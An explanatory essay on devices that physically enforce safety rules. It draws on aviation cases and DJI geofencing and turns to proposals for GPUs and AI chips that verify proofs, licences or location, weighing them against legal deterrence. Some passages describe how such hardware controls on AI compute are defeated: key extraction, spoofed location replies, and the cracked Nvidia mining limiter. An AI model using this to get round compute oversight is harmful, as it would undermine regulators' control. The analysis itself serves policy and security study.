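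The system's designers did not make avoiding the ground their first priority. FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions, ranks the requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with normal flying.
3. Avoid the ground.

If Auto GCAS can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, since pulling "up" could mean pulling towards the ground. Tegmark and Omohundro instead want their devices to block any action they can't verify. A GPU can safely refuse to run a program, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its computers finish checking. An attacker who could corrupt the sensor data might disable Auto GCAS without touching the system itself.

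Equipment failures can have the same effect. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, many people asked why it did not yet have Auto GCAS. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against assuming the system would have saved the aircraft, because Auto GCAS relies on data from the mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails.

The prediction also depends on a model of how each type of aircraft flies. Fighters can climb steeply, so a single pull-up is enough, but slower aircraft may have to turn left or right as they climb. Engineers fit a model of each manoeuvre to simulations or flight tests, and checking this model is critical to verifying the system, according to the FAA VAIL project.

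The second requirement is harder to write for small private aircraft, which often fly close to the ground on purpose. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) evaluated a version that NASA designed for these aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, it prevented 98.5% of crashes. They then replayed records of more than 8,000 real flights and found that it would have taken over unnecessarily on more than 30% of them. Many of these cases were near airports. Some involved pilots practising emergency landings or touching down briefly before taking off again, manoeuvres that look very much like the start of a crash.

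Pilots tend to switch off a system that interrupts them this often. RTCA's *January Plenaries* describes two aircraft that hit mountains after their pilots silenced a terrain warning system to avoid unwanted alerts. One of these crashes, in Alaska in 2015, killed the pilot and eight passengers. So a rule that forbids too much can be dangerous if someone can switch it off, even if the rule itself never permits a crash.

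### What a proof found in ACAS X

ACAS X, a system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives pilots advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", to help them avoid other aircraft. It is meant to prevent near-collisions, in which another aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It chooses its advice using a table of scores that its designers produced by computer optimisation. The table is far too large to check by hand.

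*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a theorem about when each piece of advice is safe, then compares the theorem with the table, which covers 648 billion combinations of height, speed, distance and earlier advice. The comparison took about eight days on a computer cluster with 480 processor cores.

The first version of the theorem required advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. By that standard, the table contained about 15 billion counterexamples, cases where it gave unsafe advice although a provably safe alternative existed. Many were harmless, because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later and is designed not to alarm pilots too early. Jeannin and colleagues then proved a second version that allowed for later corrections, which left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending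 on how quickly and sharply pilots were assumed to react. Some of those may also be safe, because the theorem is conservative.

Others were real mistakes. In one case, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second towards another that is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. They will pass in 20 seconds. If both keep going, the first aircraft climbs 660 feet while the second descends 500 feet, so they pass 560 feet apart. But ACAS X tells the first pilot not to climb. A pilot who levels off at the expected rate gains only about 68 feet and passes 32 feet below the other aircraft. Following the advice would cause a near-collision unless the system corrected it in time.

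The designers had already found this problem in simulations and were fixing it, but the proof allowed a far more systematic search and produced difficult cases for them to test. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because they checked only the points listed in the table and ACAS X also has to estimate scores between those points.

The comparison also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and that the other aircraft would keep flying straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) dropped the last assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who make independent decisions. It identified conditions under which the first pilot can avoid a collision whatever the second does. It still had to limit how sharply the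 second aircraft could climb or descend, because no strategy works against an aircraft that can outmanoeuvre yours. The earlier proofs also make an assumption about the pilot's reaction time, as *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) points out.

### When the sensors are wrong

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of the three units that measured its speed and movement began sending false values. Some were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The wing stalls if this angle is too large. The Airbus A330's computers reacted to the false values by pushing the nose down.

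The captain pulled back on his control stick immediately, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. Almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. The aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to the nearest suitable airport. *In-flight upset* (2011), the official report by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, says at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured.

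The computers already compared several sensors, as Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, by checking the three units against each other. If one of the two units they normally used suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers relied on an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well for single errors, but a second false value 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. Reviews, tests and a formal safety assessment had all missed the flaw. It had affected an aircraft's path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, which was rare enough to meet the certification requirements for a failure of that severity.

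Formal verification could find this kind of flaw, because a proof can cover every possible sequence of false values. But somebody would first have had to write the requirement that no sequence of values from one faulty unit may push the nose down. The ATSB found that the designers had not fully considered what frequent false values could do. Airbus redesigned the calculation after the accident.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a much less careful design. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too large, and it relied on one sensor at a time although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21° too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the pilots raised the nose more than 20 times, and MCAS kept pushing it down until the aircraft hit the sea. All 189 people on board died. Another false reading led to the crash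 of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

Pilots could stop MCAS with a pair of switches, but Boeing had left the software out of their manuals. The Ethiopian crew used the switches but then had to raise the nose by turning a wheel by hand, and at that speed the forces on the tail were too great for them to turn it. An override is a weak safeguard if it works only when the crew is calm and the plane is flying at moderate speed. Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both sensors and stops acting if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and never so strongly that pilots can't counteract it with the control column.

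Switching the protection off can also be dangerous. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the A330's computers stopped enforcing the limits that normally prevent a stall. The confused crew pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft, which fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Designers have to decide whether the automatic system or the pilot is more likely to make a fatal mistake when the sensors are unreliable, and the answer can differ between emergencies.

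### Who may override the device

Airbus and Boeing have long disagreed about which of a pilot's commands a computer should be able to refuse. On a modern Airbus in normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67° or pulling more than about 2.5 times the force of gravity. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel begins to resist at 35° of bank, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

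A hard limit lets a pilot pull the stick all the way back to avoid a mountain or another aircraft without worrying about breaking the wings. Supporters of Boeing's approach point to a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. Pulling out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity damaged the aircraft, but the crew landed it. A strict limit might have made that recovery impossible, although good automatic protection might have prevented the dive. Both companies' limits restrict how an aircraft flies but not where it goes, so neither would stop a pilot from flying smoothly into a building.

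During the development of Auto GCAS, testers initially let pilots override it at any time, because pilots insisted on having the final say. NLR reports that testing changed their minds, because even a slight push in the wrong direction could send the aircraft below its intended minimum height. The F-16 version still has an override.

Human judgement also failed over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002. Two aircraft were on a collision course, and an air traffic controller told one crew to descend. Seconds later, as they began descending, their automatic warning system told them to climb, while the other aircraft's system told its crew to descend. The controller repeated his instruction, and the first crew kept descending. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. If both crews had followed their warning systems, they would probably have survived.

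After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed going much further. Under his proposal, Soft Walls, an airliner would carry a database of forbidden zones and resist any attempt to enter them. Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism* (2001) says that he was working with Boeing and that the system would take years to introduce. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing's research division, Phantom Works, was involved.

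The walls were "soft" because resistance would build gradually. SpaceDaily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay* gives the example of a pilot who banks left towards a forbidden zone while the aircraft's computers bank right to compensate. If the pilot kept trying, the resistance would become strong enough to keep the aircraft out. Everywhere else, the pilot would fly normally. In *Force field to repel hijacked planes*, Lee said he wanted to restrict the airspace while preserving "the maximum amount of pilot authority".

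Pilots objected that an emergency might force them to cross a forbidden zone, and that a faulty computer could push a working aircraft off course. Lee replied to the first objection that no emergency could justify trying to land on Fifth Avenue. That is convincing for a zone around Manhattan's skyscrapers, but less so for a large zone next to an airport, because the quickest route to a runway might cross a corner of the zone. Smaller zones would make such conflicts rarer but leave aircraft less room to turn away from a building.

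The second objection is harder to answer, especially after Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX. If the pilots have an override, a hijacker can use it or force them to. If only someone on the ground can override the system, the aircraft needs a radio link, and Lee had criticised rival proposals because attackers could jam or hack their links. Soft Walls therefore had to work without any override, which meant that its position data and maps had to be more trustworthy than the pilots. Airlines never adopted the system.

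### Drones and the end of DJI's flight bans

Drones are an easier case, since they carry no passengers and can usually stop and hover. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, began using geofencing in 2013. Its drones used satellite navigation to check their position against a map and would not enter certain areas, such as those around major airports. Owners with permission to fly in a restricted area could apply to unlock it, and others bought modified software that removed the limits.

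In January 2025, DJI replaced these bans in the United States with warnings that the operator can dismiss. It had already made similar changes in several European countries and said it had seen no evidence of greater risk there. The company argued that the law makes operators responsible for where they fly and that the FAA had never required automatic bans. The bans had also delayed legitimate flights, including some by emergency services. By then, American rules required most drones to broadcast their identity, which helped the authorities find people who broke the law.

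Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that the change could greatly affect safety, particularly among operators who know little about airspace restrictions. The announcement came a few days after a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The old system was still in force then but did not prevent the collision.

DJI's decision shows that a manufacturer may remove a physical limit even when it works as designed, if honest users find it inconvenient and no regulator requires it. The decision doesn't show that geofencing failed, because nobody knows how many careless flights it had stopped. Geofencing was probably much better at stopping careless operators than determined ones, who could buy a way around it.

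### A lock that obeyed its rule

After September 2001, airlines fitted armoured cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit and the co-pilot locked him out. The co-pilot then set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The captain tried to get back in but could not, and about ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

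The lock did what its designers intended. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code in case the pilots had lost consciousness, but anyone in the cockpit could refuse the request and disable the keypad for several minutes. In simplified form, the rule was:

the door opens from outside if and only if someone inside allows it, or someone outside enters the emergency code and nobody inside refuses

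A formal proof could have shown that the lock met this specification. The French accident investigators concluded that the features that kept intruders out had also made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the crash. The rule was based on a threat model in which attackers were outside the door and the people inside could be trusted.

The opposite rule, under which the emergency code always opens the door, would have let the captain in, but it would also let in a hijacker who had forced a crew member to reveal the code. A designer can add conditions, such as requiring two crew members outside to enter separate codes, but a group of hijackers could threaten both. Europe's aviation regulator responded to the crash by recommending that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, which relies on people to protect passengers when the rule fails. The regulator relaxed the recommendation the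 following year.

A different physical rule, one against flying into terrain, might have saved the aircraft. Computers that enforced it, as Auto GCAS does, could have rejected the descent to 100 feet over the Alps or pulled up before the impact. But the co-pilot would have switched the protection off if he could. That is a reason to build the system without an override, while the 737 MAX accidents are a reason to include one that pilots can use easily.

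A rough calculation suggests how reliable a system without an override would have to be. Suppose airlines make 35 million flights a year and a pilot deliberately crashes an airliner once every five years, or once in 175 million flights. A system that prevented all of these crashes would still do more harm than good if its own errors caused crashes more often than that. The Qantas fault was not fatal, but it occurred once in 28 million flight hours, or about once in 5.6 million flights if each lasts five hours. The system's fatal errors would therefore have to be about 30 times rarer than that fault in the A330's computers.

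Powerful AI adversaries would increase both dangers. They might help more people seize aircraft, which would strengthen the case for removing the override. They might also feed false positions or sensor readings to thousands of aircraft at once, and pilots without an override could do nothing about it.

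## Can a GPU tell forbidden computation from permitted computation?

An aircraft's computer can compare the aircraft's position with a map of forbidden areas. A GPU has no equivalent map, because almost all its work is arithmetic on arrays of numbers. A typical step in a neural network multiplies an array of weights by an array of data. Suppose the weights are 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, and the data are 5 and 6. The GPU calculates 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39, then passes both results to the next step. The numbers could describe a photograph, a sentence or a protein.

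A model that designs vaccines and a model that designs viruses could run the same program on arrays of the same size and differ only in their weights. Even checking the weights may not be enough to tell whether a computation is forbidden, because a chatbot uses the same weights whether someone asks for help with a vaccine or with a virus.

A regulator could give the chip a list of hashes of known dangerous models. But if the owner changed a single weight slightly, the model would behave as before and its hash would no longer be on the list. A list of approved models is much harder to get around, but someone has to decide which models to approve.

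### Rules from easiest to hardest

Some rules for GPUs require only a signature check, while others require knowledge that no chip could have.

| Rule | What the chip has to check | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved software | Signatures on the program and perhaps the weights | Whether the approval was wise |
| Stay below a certain amount of computation | A count of operations | What the computation is for |
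| Work only in permitted places | A trustworthy location | What the chip runs there, and for whom |
| Run only programs with a certain property | A proof about the program | Any behaviour the property doesn't mention |
| Cause no harm | The effects of every output on the world | Nothing, but no chip could check it |

A rule that only signed software may run is the easiest to enforce, since secure boot already works this way. But if the rule covers only the program, an owner can run any model by loading its weights into an approved program. If the rule also covers the weights, training becomes difficult, because a training job changes them at every step. A job with 100,000 steps produces 100,000 versions of the model, and no authority could examine each one. The authority would have to approve the training program and the data instead, without knowing exactly what model they would produce.

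Counting operations doesn't require knowing the weights. Multiplying two n × n arrays by the standard method takes n³ multiplications and n³ − n² additions, whatever numbers they contain. For n = 1,000, that is 1,999,000,000 operations. So a guarantee processor or a metered licence can limit the size of a job without anyone understanding the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related limit on how many AI chips an owner can connect together.

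These limits treat a climate simulation and a training job of the same size alike. They also become less strict as methods improve. If the computation needed to train a given model halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, well under a chip's fixed limit of 10^26.

How hard it is to prove something about a program depends on the property. It is fairly easy to prove that a program stops after a certain number of steps, stays within its own memory or never opens a network connection, because these properties usually don't depend on a model's weights. It is harder to prove that a language model will never explain how to make a nerve agent, because that depends on billions of weights and on how "explain" is defined.

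### Interval bounds

In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list, Hatfield-Dodds predicted that one project would not produce useful bounds, because GPU behaviour varies from run to run and GPUs use several number formats. Omohundro replied that a proof only has to establish a range that certainly contains the result and doesn't overlap with anything unsafe.

Interval arithmetic is a simple way to find such a range. The prover runs the calculation on ranges instead of single numbers. To subtract one range from another, it takes the smallest and largest differences that are possible:

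[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

Omohundro used a very short program, f(x) = x − x, to show how this can go wrong. The result is always 0. But if x can be anything in [0, 1], the formula gives:

[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]

The formula lets the first x be 1 while the second is 0, even though they are the same number. The range is valid because it contains the true result, 0, but it is far too wide. If any result above 0.5 were unsafe, the prover would fail to approve a safe program.

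The prover can get a more precise answer by dividing the input range into n equal pieces and checking each piece separately. Each piece gives a result between −1/n and 1/n, so using a thousand pieces narrows the result to ±0.001. But a program with ten inputs, each divided into a thousand pieces, has 1,000^10 = 10^30 combinations to check, and a language model has far more than ten inputs.

The ranges can also widen at every layer of a network. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Two layers in a row restore the original numbers, so 100 layers change nothing. But interval arithmetic makes both ranges √2 times wider at each layer. After 100 layers, they are 2^50 (about 10^15) times too wide.

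A critic in the discussion expected this to happen in practice. He thought the bounds for a version of Llama 3 with 405 billion weights would be too wide to be informative, and said they become very wide even for tiny models trained on toy tasks. Omohundro agreed that simple intervals can fail badly on complicated functions, but pointed out that better methods track how the quantities are related. For example, a prover that records that both copies of x are the same number can immediately derive x − x = 0. He expected advanced AI provers to find much tighter bounds.

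The critic replied that the time needed to track every relationship would grow exponentially with the size of the network. A clever proof might need only a few of these relationships, so useful bounds may still be possible for some large networks. But someone would have to discover which relationships matter, and nobody knows how to do that for a large language model. Omohundro himself conceded that bounding the behaviour of such networks might not be fruitful.

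### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round most fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 and loses the 1. A GPU divides a long sum among many circuits, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on which circuit finishes first. Two runs of the same program can therefore give slightly different totals. If a language model's two highest-scoring next words are almost tied, that difference can change which word it outputs, and the rest of the answer may change too.

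Omohundro is right that a proof can cover this. For n numbers added in any order, the rounding error is at most about:

(n − 1) × 2^−24 × (the sum of the numbers' sizes)

When a GPU adds 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, the error is at most about 0.06, even if an attacker chooses the order. Engineers can also make a GPU add in a fixed order, though this usually makes it slower. A fixed order would also help a guarantee processor, which could then repeat a calculation without having to allow for harmless differences.

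But an error of 0.06 at one step becomes part of the input range for the next, and those ranges can grow as they do in the 100-layer example. The critic thought that an attacker who controlled every rounding difference in a modern AI system could steer it towards dangerous behaviour. In practice, people assume that the differences are random, which is reasonable for ordinary use, but the 2023 proposal was meant to remove such assumptions.

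### Verified programs in place of neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. AI developers would use neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then turn the results into ordinary programs with proofs. The GPU would check those proofs and would never have to evaluate a neural network.

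Their argument depends on a difference between training a neural network and running it. A network learns well because a small change in a weight usually causes a small change in its error, so the training program can improve the weights gradually. An ordinary program is much harder to improve this way because changing one character may break it completely. They argue that the network's advantage no longer matters after training, and that an ordinary program using the same algorithm should run at least as fast.

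They describe two ways to get the program. The AI system could write it directly, as a physicist writes down equations for motion that people had understood only by instinct. They worry that an AI system might need human-level general intelligence before it could do this for everything it knows, which some researchers think would be too late. Alternatively, a second AI system could examine the first one's weights and work out the algorithm, a task in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their results.

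They propose testing such methods on problems with known answers. Researchers could train a network on unsorted lists and their sorted versions, then ask an AI system to recover a sorting program from the network. The specification is short. If the input is a list x and the output is a list y of length n, then:

y contains exactly the same items as x, and yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1

A chip could check a proof that the recovered program meets this specification, without any information about the network.

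Most tasks people want AI systems to do are harder to specify than sorting. Tegmark and Omohundro note that machine-learned translators and chatbots do better than anything people know how to program. A program extracted from a translator would have to encode two languages, with their idioms and exceptions, and many incomplete facts about the world. It might be an enormous table of numbers with some code around it, in which case it would be about as hard to verify as the network. A proof would also need a formal definition of a good translation, and none exists.

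The critic thought that relying on such programs was almost certain to be cripplingly uncompetitive, even after a massive effort to improve verification. He and Omohundro may each be right about different uses. A DNA synthesiser or a motor needs only a limited set of commands, so a small verified program could control it while a neural network made suggestions, and the loss in performance might be acceptable. Developers of a general-purpose assistant or a scientific research system would probably have to give up most of what makes it useful. In late 2026 the leading AI systems are still neural networks, and a GPU that blocked them would have few buyers unless a law required its use.

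### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to make a GPU recognise an unwanted use. In early 2021, people were buying so many of its graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers couldn't get them. Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by about half.

Recognising Ethereum mining was much easier than recognising dangerous AI. Ethereum miners all had to repeat one published calculation, since the network accepted no other. Each attempt made 64 reads from unpredictable places in a table of about 4 gigabytes, which is unusual for a game. Nvidia said that its driver (the software that operates the card) checked for specific features of the mining algorithm. It also said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the mining limit.

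The card went on sale in late February 2021. By mid-March, Nvidia had accidentally published a driver containing code meant for internal development, which removed the limit in some configurations. A signature check would not have stopped this driver, because it came from Nvidia.

Nvidia released a revised limiter that May and added it to several other models. By August, the makers of one mining program had recovered about 70% of a card's full mining speed. In May 2022, other developers announced that they had recovered all of it. Four months later, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining, and the limiter no longer had a purpose.

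The attackers had strong financial reasons to succeed, could buy as many cards as they needed and could test each idea immediately. An owner who wanted to run a forbidden AI model would have the same advantages and more freedom to change the computation. Miners had to perform the published calculation, but an AI developer can change the array sizes, the order of steps or the whole method and still get a useful model.

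Nvidia's limiter was a commercial measure on a consumer product, and the company might try harder if national security were at stake. The limiter did not require signed code or proofs, so its history is poor evidence about a chip that does. It is much better evidence against trying to recognise a forbidden program from the pattern of its activity.

### What current GPUs check

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs do check signatures on their own firmware. Beginning with the H100, they have also supported confidential computing.

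This protects the customer's program from the company that operates the server, although researchers with physical access have broken that protection. It doesn't restrict what the customer runs, and if it works, it makes the program harder for the operator to inspect. A regulator could use attestation to confirm that a company had run an approved program, but the GPU would also run an unapproved one.

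Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence, software it introduced in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia markets it to customers for monitoring the health of thousands of GPUs, but that it can also give a chip's approximate location. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia confirmed the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

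On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use chip-tracking software. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says that the software will verify which chips these companies have and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one very large data centre can hold.

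TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or punish companies that break it. Nvidia can presumably refuse to sell them more chips, but that won't recover chips they have already moved.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Satellite navigation works badly for GPUs, because the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a better method, which uses the time a message takes to reach the chip and come back:

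1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the total delay.
4. From the delay, it calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If v is this speed and t is the delay, the distance d satisfies:

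d ≤ vt/2

The formula divides by two because the message travels there and back. A delay of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km. Slow equipment and indirect cables lengthen the delay, so the chip may be much closer than this, but it can't be farther away.

Suppose a company has permission to use its chips in Malaysia, and the landmark server is in Singapore. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there through fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is not in China. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be as far as 2,500 km away, so it could be in China. It may also be in Malaysia on a slow connection, so an inspector would have to investigate or try a closer server.

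A smuggler could use radio links, which carry signals at almost 300,000 km a second. That raises the distance limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan. In this narrow respect, the method comes close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want, since it relies on a physical limit, the speed of light, that no attacker can exceed.

The delay shows only that something with the chip's key is near the server. If an owner extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can answer the server's checks while the GPU works in China. The owner could also move a chip between checks, so the server has to check often and decide how long a chip can go without responding before that is suspicious.

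Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, estimates that worldwide coverage would require 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Transformer also reports an estimate of less than $1 million for the firmware update. Both amounts are far less than the price of the chips.

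A GPU in a permitted location can still train a forbidden model or be rented by a forbidden customer. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying the chips. A location check on a GPU in Malaysia would give the same result whoever was renting it.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from buying advanced AI chips legally and then smuggling them to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

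Bill Huizenga, its main sponsor in the House of Representatives, offered a version in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It doesn't have to be part of the chip. The options include:

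- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all the chips under its control;
- location checks using signals to and from a landmark server.

The text also provides for rules on reporting evidence of tampering and chips whose location nobody can confirm. Within two years, the department would have to study stronger mechanisms, including the cost of defeating them on a large scale. That cost is the right thing to ask about for a rule covering large groups of chips, as it was for Petrie's off-switches.

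The June text explicitly does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It also doesn't apply to chips in the United States. A chip that detected it was in a forbidden country could therefore trigger a report to Washington and keep working normally.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, criticises the deadlines and inspections in the committee's March version of the bill. The original bill would have required a mechanism within 180 days, but the March version allows a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise. A company that knows the date could bring its chips back, or hide others, before the inspectors arrive.

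By 4 December 2026, the bill had a good chance of becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it had passed one every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the Chip Security Act had changed very little during the negotiations.

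### Objections from the industry and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

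The claim that tracking may be infeasible looks weak. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software for checking location is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence further weakens the claim.

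The group also objects to the industry's demand that companies test the technology around the world before any law requires it. It argues that such a test may never happen without a requirement. The industry's stronger argument is that nobody has used the method against smugglers on a large scale. A demonstration with cooperative owners can't show how often the method would fail if thousands of owners had reasons to cheat.

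The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the act could create new security vulnerabilities in American chips and that policymakers might later require kill switches. A feature that only answers location requests gives an attacker much less power than one that can stop a chip, but it is still extra code with access to a secret key. Under Huizenga's text, the department must prioritize reducing risks to cybersecurity and confidentiality when it considers stronger mechanisms.

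Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, after the bill appeared. Nvidia responded that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and that both were bad ideas. Transformer points out that locating a chip by signal delay requires neither. But Nvidia could still lose business if foreign customers don't believe this. If they think an American chip reports on them or might stop working, they may buy from Huawei or another Chinese company, even if its chips are worse. The United States would then lose the sale and any control over the buyer's hardware.

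This objection is stronger for chips that enforce rules. A customer who dislikes a location check will probably object even more to a proof checker that another government controls. Publishing the design might help, but buyers would still need to trust whoever could change the checker's rules.

### Foster's plan for licensed chips

Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. In 2025 Foster, who was a particle physicist and designed several computer chips before he entered Congress, told Reuters that he was planning a bill with two parts. One would track chips to make sure they stayed where their export licences allowed, and the other would prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act includes the tracking but not the startup block. According to Infobae, he will propose next year that advanced processors need a licence to operate and must verify it before going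 online.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) had already described a scheme much like Petrie's metered licences, in which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew the chip's key periodically instead of after a set number of operations.

This would hinder a smuggler much more than a location check would, because the chip would stop working when its licence expired. But it would require the kind of mechanism that Huizenga's text avoids, and it would bring back all the problems of protecting the module from the owner and the keys from thieves.

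Foster's plan would control which chips may run, but a licensed chip would run harmful models as well as harmless ones. To control the code, the licence would also have to identify approved software, and the chip would have to check the software's signature. Otherwise the authority would have to inspect a company's work before renewing the company's licences.

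## Physical prevention compared with legal sanctions

Most laws leave people physically able to break them. A company can train a forbidden model on ordinary GPUs, and a court decides afterwards what to do about it. Tegmark and Omohundro want to prevent the violation instead. Under a provable contract, they write, a device complies because it is physically unable to do anything else, and "not by fear of sanctions from a court".

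A rich enough owner can probably break into any device now on sale, and some people will escape legal penalties, so the practical choice is between two imperfect methods of enforcement.

### How much a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the best-known account of deterrence in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Let g be the extra gain from the offence, p the probability of punishment and f the fine. Someone who cares only about the average result will offend when:

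g > p × f

Suppose the fine for an unlicensed training job is $10 million and offenders have a 10% chance of paying it. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million, so the fine deters only companies that would gain less than $1 million from the job.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, add that a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth. If the company has only $2 million, the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × $2 million = $0.2 million, even if a court sets the fine at $10 million. Prison can deter people who have no money, but sentences also have a maximum, and courts cannot imprison a company.

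The government could catch more offenders, but that is expensive. Becker cites American figures for 1965, when spending on police and courts averaged about $500 per reported serious crime and $2,000 per arrest. That implies about one arrest for every four reported crimes, and some of those arrests will not have led to a conviction. Raising the fine costs much less, until the fine reaches what offenders own. Becker also mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of punishment affects crime more than changing its severity.

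In *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, Fleury (2019) explains Becker's argument that because crime and fighting it are both costly, the cheapest policy for society leaves some crimes unprevented. This reasoning is reasonable for shoplifting but much harder to accept for an offence that could kill millions of people. If an engineered virus would do $1 trillion of damage and its makers had a 10% chance of punishment, the fine would have to be $10 trillion for the expected penalty to equal the harm. No offender could pay that, and some terrorists don't expect to survive their attack. The case for physically preventing such offences is therefore very strong.

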